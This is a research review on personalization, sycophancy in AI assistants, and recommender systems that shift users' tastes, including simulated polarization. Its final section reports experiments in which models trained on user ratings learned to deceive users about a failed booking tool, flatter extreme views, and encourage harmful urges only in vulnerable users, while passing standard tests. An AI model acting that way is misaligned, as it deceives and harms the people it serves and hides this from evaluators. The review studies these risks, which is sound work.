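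An average increase of 7 points is much less alarming than one of 45, and it comes from a test designed to provoke agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens to real users. But the increase appeared in all 14 models and was just as large for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones.

### Warmth and independence of judgment

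An assistant can be kind to someone and still tell them they are wrong. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) therefore measures emotional validation separately from independence of judgment. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of invented people, including their age, job, intelligence and personality. A judge model then compared each personalized reply with a generic reply to the same message. If personalization had no effect, the judge would pick the personalized reply as more validating half the time.

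Personalized replies were more validating in 65.8% of comparisons when users asked for advice and in 63.8% when they asked for a moral judgment. Independence depended on the setting:

- In advice, the judge rated the personalized reply as more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8% of comparisons, so personalization made the models challenge users more.
- In moral judgments, personalization made no consistent difference to whether a model accepted the user's framing or held the user responsible.
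- In debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl think the advice result arises because a profile gives the model material to diagnose the user. For example, a user whose profile describes them as anxious might ask how to make colleagues answer emails faster. The model could reply that the real problem is how the user copes with waiting. That reply is independent, but it may be wrong, because it rests on a guess about the user's personality.

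In longer debates, one model defended a position for ten rounds against another model playing the user. The defender gave in more often when the opponent's arguments drew on supposed personal experience, but not when the defender was given a description of the opponent. The descriptions contained traits and circumstances but no political opinions, so the study mostly tests the effect of knowing who someone is and provides less evidence about the effect of knowing what they believe.

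### Where the definitions of sycophancy conflict

Two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, report larger effects. The first is PRISK. To build it, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured omissions directly. They paired 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice and collected all the options that models suggested, about 20 per request. Then they labeled which options would be useful to which person. The score for a reply is

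$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of options useful to that person and $C$ is the set of options in the reply. If ten options would be useful and the reply mentions four of them, the score is 0.4.

Across 13 models, the average score fell from about 81% without a profile to about 43% with one. Some of this drop may be an improvement, because a person may prefer four well-chosen options to eight. But the options that went missing also varied with the person's gender, age and physical health, which is hard to call good selection because the researchers had labeled those options as useful to that person.

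PRISK measures sycophancy by comparing a personalized reply with a general reply to the same question and scoring how far the personalized one has moved toward the user's preferences. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 without a profile and 0.9 with one. Reversing the preference stated in the profile flipped 94.8% of the replies to the opposite side. The profile clearly drove the answers, but whether that is a fault depends on the question.

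The second benchmark, *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), has 1,700 test items based on the long conversations of 20 people. It counts three behaviors as sycophantic: accepting a false fact, confirming a memory of something that never happened, and taking the user's side in a moral dilemma whatever the circumstances. GPT-4o Mini's score for resisting false facts fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. Its score on moral dilemmas fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. The headline result is that memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, but this doesn't measure agreement, because more than three quarters of the items test for irrelevant personal references or repetition.

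Hu and colleagues also looked for a cause and found that the memory systems retrieved notes even when they were unrelated to the question. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. In the vegetable example, the note about protein would have counted for more than the request itself.

The large effect on false facts seems to contradict Kelley and Riedl, who found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual exam questions. The difference probably comes from how the tests were built. Hu and colleagues wrote false claims related to each user's profile, while Kelley and Riedl paired standard questions with random user profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since only a matching profile had much effect.

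The definitions are harder to reconcile.

| Study | What counts as sycophantic | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Suggesting no fault in a personal conflict, or reflecting the user's political views | A Reddit verdict, or the user's own rating |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction | A label for whether the claim is valid |
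| Kelley and Riedl | More validation and more acceptance of the user's position, scored separately | A generic reply |
| Wang and colleagues | Drifting toward the user's preferences, or siding with a user who is at fault | A general reply, or a Reddit verdict |
| Hu and colleagues | Accepting false facts or memories, or always taking the user's side | A judge model's standard of full resistance |

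Suppose a user's profile says they value flexibility and prefer renting. They ask whether to buy a home, and the assistant recommends renting. This looks like sycophancy under Wang and colleagues' definition, because a general answer would have weighed both options evenly. It doesn't under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, because the user has made no false claim and a genuine preference deserves respect. The same answer could count as a failure in one study and as successful personalization in another, which is probably part of why the effects range from a few points to near-total collapse.

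Batzner, Stocker and colleagues had already warned in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025) that tests using descriptions of users may confuse personalization with sycophancy. None of the measures they reviewed asked people whether they perceived the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues suggest terms like "agreeableness bias" for tests that don't ask this. The correction is sensible, but human perception can't be the only standard, because flattery works best on people who don't notice it.

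Filter bubbles are mostly a concern when an assistant agrees with users when it shouldn't or leaves out information they would find useful. An assistant can respect someone's wish to rent without trapping them in a filter bubble, but if it hides the costs of renting or confirms a false belief about mortgage rates, it makes it harder for them to find out that they are wrong.

Newer benchmarks, including *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), examine sycophancy that involves an assistant's memory. The second looks at assistants that save a user's claims for later use. An assistant that stores a mistaken claim as fact can repeat it weeks later in a conversation where the user never mentioned it. This would resemble the loop Pariser described, with a saved note in place of a click.

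### What people do when they talk to assistants

Benchmarks measure replies, and most of them use invented users. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early study of real people, looked at selective exposure, the habit of seeking information that fits one's existing views. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, people searched more selectively when they used a language model to learn about political topics. This narrowing begins with the user's questions and doesn't require the assistant to remember anything. For example, a person who asks why rent control fails will get a different answer from one who asks whether it fails.

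Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how people and a chatbot influence each other. They gave each of 266 Americans a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a fixed statement that opposed their view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and instructed to take the opposite side. For half of the debaters, the researchers also gave the chatbot the person's demographics, related opinions and written argument on the topic.

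People changed their positions less than the chatbots did. On a five-point scale, people's answers moved by an average of 0.75 points after the fixed statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalized one, and chance could explain those differences. The chatbots moved by 1.19 points without personal information and 1.48 with it. In both chatbot groups, the distance between person and chatbot fell by about half, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the person's view. It usually moved toward the middle without switching sides.

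Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplifies these shifts, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that chatbots shift at all. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the two chatbots' shifts differ by about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

The participants underestimated how far the chatbot had moved toward them. They also rated the personalized chatbot as no more sycophantic than the standard one. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions, found that memory didn't change how appropriate or competent a chatbot seemed. Users may therefore not notice if a personalized assistant leans toward them.

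This experiment started from disagreement, but assistants in daily use aren't instructed to argue with users. The worry is that an assistant will agree from the first message and the user will take this as independent confirmation. A ten-minute debate can't show what months of such agreement would do.

### Evidence that assistants make people more alike

Research on writing suggests that assistants bring people's views closer together. If assistants told everyone what they already thought, those views should stay apart or move further apart. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o Mini. Among those who let the model write much of the text, nearly 70% more essays were neutral on the question. These writers were also more likely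 to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

The random assignment doesn't show what caused the neutral essays, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

The second part of the study avoids this problem by comparing how students and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the feedback to models from three companies. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger, and all three companies' models shifted the essays in the same direction.

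This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks and that America may not be ready for them. A model changed this to say that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits and that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently, which turned the student's doubt about the technology into a concern about timing.

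Individual variety and collective variety can also move in opposite directions. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from a language model widened the range of individuals' ideas but made the group's output more similar. Many of the ideas people gained were the same. Netflix's better recommendations, by contrast, increased collective variety by spreading viewing over more titles.

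### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that convergence could reinforce itself. Language models learn from people, people learn from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write and prefer. If nobody accounts for this loop, an opinion can look better supported each time it goes through.

Their mathematical version has one assistant and $N-1$ people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps collecting noisy measurements. The assistant gives each person's estimate a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the assistant's estimate a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. If $p$ is the confidence that comes from a participant's own measurements and $q$ is their total confidence, then

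$$q_{\text{person}}(t+1) = p(t+1) + \lambda_2\, q_{\text{AI}}(t)$$

$$q_{\text{AI}}(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q_{\text{person}}(t)$$

People mistakenly treat the assistant's estimate as new evidence when it already contains their own. Each trip from the people to the assistant and back multiplies old confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from real measurements grows steadily. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the factor is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth.

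With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues also argue that the danger remains when an assistant is personalized, because each user then gets a small echo chamber in place of one large shared one.

Their formula suggests that an echo chamber is harder to create with only two members. With one person and one assistant, lock-in requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to be greater than 1, so at least one of them must give the other's opinion more weight than their own evidence. Weights of 0.1, which were almost enough for a group of 100, give a product of only 0.01 here. But a sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to the user's opinion. If it gives the user's view twice the weight of its own evidence, and the user gives its answers 0.6 times the weight of theirs, the product is 1.2 and the pair can lock in.

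The model leaves out a lot, including conversations between people and anything an assistant learns from sources other than its users. The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized their own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one extreme. This shows the process can happen among language models, which may be much more suggestible than people.

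Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence is mixed. They analyzed about 838,000 conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over time, that variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. But when they followed the most active users individually, the decline was statistically significant on only two of six measures. They call this early-stage evidence. People may also write about a narrower range of subjects without changing what they believe.

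### How pooled training and memory work together

These findings can coexist because training and memory affect different parts of an answer. Training on pooled ratings makes answers more alike because every user gets an assistant with the same habits of phrasing, usual examples and preference for balanced conclusions. Memory then makes answers differ where the assistant knows something relevant about the user.

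Whether the result counts as fragmentation depends on the comparison. Suppose two people's views on a policy are at 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant without memory gives both an answer at 0.5, while an assistant with memory gives the first person 0.4 and the second 0.6. The answers with memory are further apart than the answers without it, but still much closer together than the two people's own views. Studies of sycophancy usually make the first comparison, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' text with what people write by themselves.

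The balance could change. An assistant with a fuller memory, or one rewarded in training for pleasing each user separately, might answer at 0.2 and 0.8. But agreement doesn't always increase. Memory profiles had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 in Jain and colleagues' test, and a matching profile had almost none on Claude 4.6 Opus in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. Many of the models in these studies are at least a generation old, so the exact effect sizes are unlikely to hold for current assistants.

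Personalization can narrow what people see, by an amount that depends on the design. That part of the filter-bubble thesis holds up for assistants as well as feeds. But none of these studies compares a personalized answer with what the same person would otherwise have read, which was the comparison that mattered most for YouTube. Someone who gets most of their news from one partisan site might hear more objections from an assistant that leans their way than they would without it. The same lean could be a real loss for someone who used to read several newspapers and now asks an assistant instead.

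## Did recommenders change what people want and believe?

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or believes caused by what a system shows or says. The experiments on filter bubbles found little or no shift in political attitudes, but most participants in the experiments on real platforms had already used those platforms for years. The experiments also didn't examine whether changing users helps a recommender system meet its objective.

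Suppose a video app's recommendations turn someone who likes cooking videos into someone who prefers poker videos. A critic could make three claims about this. The mildest is that the recommendations influenced the viewer, whose taste would have been different without them. A stronger claim is that the system had an incentive to change the viewer, because poker fans click more than cooking fans. The strongest is that the system manipulated the viewer. Evidence of influence doesn't establish an incentive, since a system can change people by accident, and an incentive doesn't establish manipulation, since a system may never act on it.

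### When influence counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is even between two people. For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four criteria:

- There is an incentive if changing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- There is intent if the system acts on that incentive reliably, in a way that looks like planning and not like chance. This doesn't require a mind, and it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility.
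- The influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- There is harm if the person is worse off than they would have been without the influence.

An incentive is usually the easiest of these to establish because it depends largely on how engineers train the system. Intent is harder because nobody can read a plan directly from a large neural network. One possible test is to change how people respond and check whether the system adjusts its behavior to keep its influence. Covertness is hard to measure because asking viewers whether an app changed their taste may prompt them to say yes. Establishing harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judging which is better. The new poker fan may have found a hobby or developed a gambling problem. Platforms could ask users how they are willing to have their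 preferences changed (their meta-preferences), but some value judgments would remain.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, though they don't settle on one definition. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation so closely to covertness, which is a good sign of manipulation on average but can mislead in particular cases. I find the warning convincing, because a shopping app could openly admit that its countdown timers exist to rush people into buying, and the timers might still work.

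### How a system can gain by changing its users

Suppose the video app makes one recommendation per round for ten rounds. Cooking videos earn an average of 0.4 clicks a round, so serving the viewer's present taste earns

$$10 \times 0.4 = 4.0 \text{ clicks}$$

Poker videos earn only 0.2 clicks a round at first. But after three rounds of them the viewer has come to like poker, and from then on poker videos earn 0.7. Changing the viewer therefore earns

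$$3 \times 0.2 + 7 \times 0.7 = 5.5 \text{ clicks}$$

A system that maximizes clicks over all ten rounds will show poker. A short-sighted system, which maximizes only the next round's clicks, will show cooking, because 0.4 is more than 0.2. Over five rounds both strategies get 2.0 clicks, so changing the viewer produces more clicks only over more than five rounds.

The calculation doesn't measure whether the change is good for the viewer. A tutoring program that gets a student to love algebra after three dull lessons could produce the same numbers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system for ordering math exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

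Some tastes can be more useful to a recommender than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mentions that more content may be available for one taste, or that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. Predictable tastes can also help. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict.

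Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the incentive as a causal path:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{user's interests} \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The system can't observe people's interests directly, and clicks can be as misleading about them as the golf photos were. It can still gain from changing those interests, because the change shows up in later clicks. Designers can't prevent this by withholding the clicks, since the system needs them to learn what people like.

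### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

Recommender systems have traditionally been short-sighted, which looks like a good safeguard. X's formula, for instance, scores a post by the reactions it will probably get, not by how it will change the user over the next month.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a system's training can pick up. In the poker example, the incentive exists for the short-sighted system too, but its training hides the incentive because it never connects today's recommendation with later clicks. Krueger and colleagues found that adding another layer of training can reveal the incentive.

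The added layer is called population-based training. Several copies of a system learn side by side. After a set number of steps, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning, and repeats. Each copy still learns only from immediate reward, but the procedure keeps the copies that score well, regardless of how they did it.

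The researchers tested this in a simple game with two moves. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A player who always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one who always defects averages −0.5, but defecting always scores higher in the current round. A learner that maximizes only its current score should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the learners almost always did. With population-based training and large populations, they often cooperated, giving up present reward for future reward even though nobody had changed the reward.

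Q-learning, a different short-sighted method, failed without the extra layer, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A player who cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tends to coincide with high scores. The method credited the current move with the previous move's effect on the score.

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service. They assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people use the service less if they dislike the top article. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only in those that were right more than 60% of the time. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving the learners between separate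 copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't benefit from its own earlier sacrifices. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

Real platforms have something similar to the extra layer, because engineers retrain their systems, adjust the settings and keep the versions that do best. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that this process could favor long-term manipulative strategies even if each version is short-sighted. For example, if a company tests two versions for two months and keeps the one with more clicks at the end, a version that happens to move people toward more clickable tastes has an advantage. That advantage could be tiny compared with ordinary differences in quality, and we can't learn its size on a real platform from the simulations.

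Companies may also deliberately make their recommenders less short-sighted. In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues wrote that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering systems that optimize long-term metrics, originally in part to reduce clickbait. Planning over months reduces a system's incentive to promote videos that disappoint people, but it also gives the system more opportunity to improve its metrics by changing users.

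### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested what a planning system would learn to do with five simulated users. In each session it made 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strong left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on the left-wing source and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also programmed users to become more likely to click on their own side's source when shown articles from the opposing side, up to a 75% chance. They based this loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people.

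The system first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and their clicks revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter of the session, it showed them mainly right-wing articles. They rarely clicked on these, but seeing them strengthened their taste for left-wing articles, which the system then showed them for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize, articles that matched their existing taste.

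Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits its influence if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's taste. This test is useful because we can apply it without deciding whether a change in taste was harmful. Such a system passes over articles that would get more clicks now, and the only explanation is the effect those articles would have on the user.

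The polarizing strategy didn't earn much more reward than a simple alternative that recommended sources at random for the first ten rounds, then stuck with whichever had done best. The alternative's random phase would also have polarized people slightly. Yet each time the researchers repeated the training, the system learned the polarizing strategy. Designers might therefore be able to avoid this behavior with little loss of reward, but they can't assume that a system will learn the less polarizing strategy just because it earns about as much.

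### Predicting a shift before release

If a platform could predict how a new recommender would change people, it could fix the recommender before anyone used it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to do this. Engineers train a model to predict how tastes change, using records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. They then simulate the new recommender, which repeatedly offers a list of items while the model predicts the person's choice and next taste. Finally, they compare the predicted shifts in taste with a set of "safe" shifts and treat large departures as a warning.

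The researchers use two references for what is safe. One is the taste the person started with. The other is the taste the person would have developed from random recommendations, which the researchers call a natural shift. Neither is supposed to be ideal. The idea is that a recommender probably isn't doing much damage if people with these other tastes would also have valued what it led them to choose. The new training objective therefore values each chosen item in three ways:

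$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, r(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, r(x_t, u_t^{\text{random}}) \,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person chooses at step $t$, and $r(x,u)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with taste $u$. The person's starting taste is $u_0$, their current taste is $u_t$, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is the taste they would have at step $t$ if the recommendations had been random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the safe references count. If both are zero, the system maximizes only engagement.

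In the poker example, suppose $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\nu_2 = 0$, and we measure value in clicks. Serving cooking videos scores 4.0 for the current taste and 4.0 for the starting taste, or 8.0 in total. Switching the viewer to poker scores 5.5 for the current taste but only 2.0 for the starting taste, because ten poker videos would have scored 0.2 each. The total is 7.5, so switching the viewer no longer scores higher than serving cooking videos.

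Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, judged by each of the three tastes.

| Recommender | Current taste | Starting taste | Taste after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with safe references | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with safe references | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

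The planning system got the most engagement, but it changed people's tastes so much that the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the safe references made the planning system much more conservative. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that might matter to a company already using a planning system.

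Those figures assume that engineers know exactly how users' tastes change. When the researchers used a model that had to learn this from past choices, it still ranked the penalized planning system above the unpenalized one. But it overestimated the unpenalized system's combined score, at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. This is a serious error for a safety check because it underestimates how far a risky system will move people.

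It is also debatable whether the safe set separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Someone who discovers astronomy through good recommendations has moved away from both references, so the method would count this against the recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also note that random recommendations could themselves leave people more polarized, in which case the changes treated as "natural" could be harmful.

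All of this work uses models and simulations. The researchers wrote the rules for how simulated people change, and in the last two studies they deliberately gave the system a way to gain by changing those people. The results show what a system could learn to do if real people followed the same rules. Experiments on real platforms are needed to find out whether recommendations change people, and by how much.

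### Turning on X's algorithm

The large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram tested only the effect of removing the ranking algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) also tested the effect of adding it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and about half of them switched to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them switched to the chronological feed.

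Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If views follow a bell curve, this is like moving someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
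- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Turning the algorithm off didn't produce the opposite shift. The estimated effect on the same combined measure was 0.017 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change more quickly than deeper political identities. But Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X that did change hostility by moving posts that expressed partisan animosity up or down the feed.

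The accounts people follow probably explain much of why turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed posts from news organizations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also favored conservative posts over liberal ones. People who were new to the algorithm began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, and posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Among participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, those who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in a chronological feed at the end of the study than those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

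People who had long used the algorithm could therefore turn it off and still see posts from many of the accounts it had led them to follow. Gauthier and colleagues think this may also have happened in the Facebook and Instagram experiment. If so, a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without the algorithm. The effects of personalization are also harder to separate from those of people's own choices, because an algorithm may have influenced whom they followed.

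A weakness of this explanation is that nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the two results come from different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were slightly older and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast, but the groups could still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The sample was also too small to test subgroups reliably, though the effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. The experiment covered one platform during one summer, so other algorithms could push people in a different direction or not at all.

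Even with these limits, I think this is good evidence that a real feed can change political opinions. It doesn't show that X's system benefited from the change. Activists' posts may have ranked highly just because people react to them. The algorithm increased engagement, but showing livelier posts would do that even if nobody's views changed. The study doesn't test whether people who became more conservative clicked more afterward.

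### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Influence can also work through what a recommender learns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a public-interest campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, stopping for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

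The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, those in the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall than the control group. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues believe the recommender found a demand it had been missing. If a system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign made the system show one anyway. When people responded, it used their reactions to give them a feed that suited them better. On this account, the recommender got better at serving viewers' tastes, which needn't have changed.

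Several results fit this explanation. Recommendations shifted toward categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch, such as games, anime and sports, and away from books and cars. Time spent on live streams, which the video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same. People also became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrity content. The main rival explanation is that the celebrity clips worked as advertisements for related videos, but then the increase should have been largest for recommended videos in the categories celebrity fans tended to watch.

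I'm less sure that the study can separate discovering a taste from creating one. Someone who always wanted more entertainment at 2 a.m. and someone who developed the habit that week would leave similar records. The researchers argue that a habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns, not reshaped their feeds, but a new habit could easily involve new videos. They acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the celebrities strengthened people's general attachment to the app. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, and the results imply that people who saw one because of the campaign increased their late-night use by 93%. I would want to see a similar result on another platform before relying on that number.

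The experiment does show that a small change to a feed can affect behavior for weeks after the change ends. But the platform's staff planned the change, not the recommender. They chose the videos and raised their scores, and the recommender then responded to the new data. A system designed only to match people's present tastes could have responded the same way. The campaign's designers wanted people to use the app less at night, but they left the recommender's objective unchanged, so it continued to learn from whatever kept people watching.

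### What would count as evidence of an incentive at work?

A recommender that acts on an incentive to change people would sometimes give up clicks now to get more later, as the simulated system did when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. It would also stop if changing people no longer led to more clicks. Neither field experiment tested for these signs.

Clickbait and angry posts provide some weaker evidence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that companies have had to explicitly demote such content, which suggests that their systems had learned to exploit people's reactions to it. But a system can learn this without planning ahead, because an angry post can earn a click immediately. People also write and share more of whatever gets attention, so the ranking system may not be the only reason such content spreads.

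Better evidence would require access that outsiders rarely have. Twitter published parts of its algorithm in 2023 but left out the trained model's weights, which researchers would need to test how the system behaves. Companies also have little reason to help with research that could show they manipulate their users. Independent researchers can randomly assign people to a feed, as they did on X, but only the platform can change what its recommender optimizes and measure whether people's tastes develop differently.

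## Can an assistant trained on its users' approval learn to manipulate them?

Several companies let anyone download their language models, so outsiders can change an assistant's training objective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained such models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the feedback a company can collect most cheaply. Two of the researchers had previously worked on the simulated recommenders that shifted users' tastes.

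### Training on simulated approval

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the assistant talked with users simulated by other language models. These users approved of some conversations and disapproved of others. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a training method that can learn from individual ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of answers, then made the approved kinds of answer more likely and the disapproved kinds less likely. The updated assistant went into the next round.

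The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
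| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The starting model had rarely behaved this way, though it already gave some of the risky advice and often agreed with users' politics. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

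Not all of these behaviors count as manipulation under the criteria that Carroll, Chan and colleagues proposed for recommenders (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). In the therapy setting, the assistant mostly backs an urge the user already has, which is closer to dangerous flattery. The booking setting is more clearly covert, since the user can't see that the tool has failed. The risky-advice setting comes closest to the worry about feeds, because the assistant changes what the user does and gets better ratings as a result. It is also the most artificial, because the researchers wrote the rule that users who took the harmful step would enjoy it, a setup they call unrealistic.

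Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Gullible or overdependent users gave the chatbot high ratings when it supported their harmful urges, and independent users didn't. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by the background information in each conversation, and the result held when the researchers left out any explicit statement that a user was gullible.

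Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't catch this behavior. The assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model, presumably because few test questions resemble a message from a vulnerable user. The researchers also had an assistant write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes openly favored deceiving people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues are cautious about inferring intent from this reasoning, because it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Extra safety training and filtering the training data helped in some settings, but neither reliably removed the harmful behavior, and both sometimes made it harder to detect.

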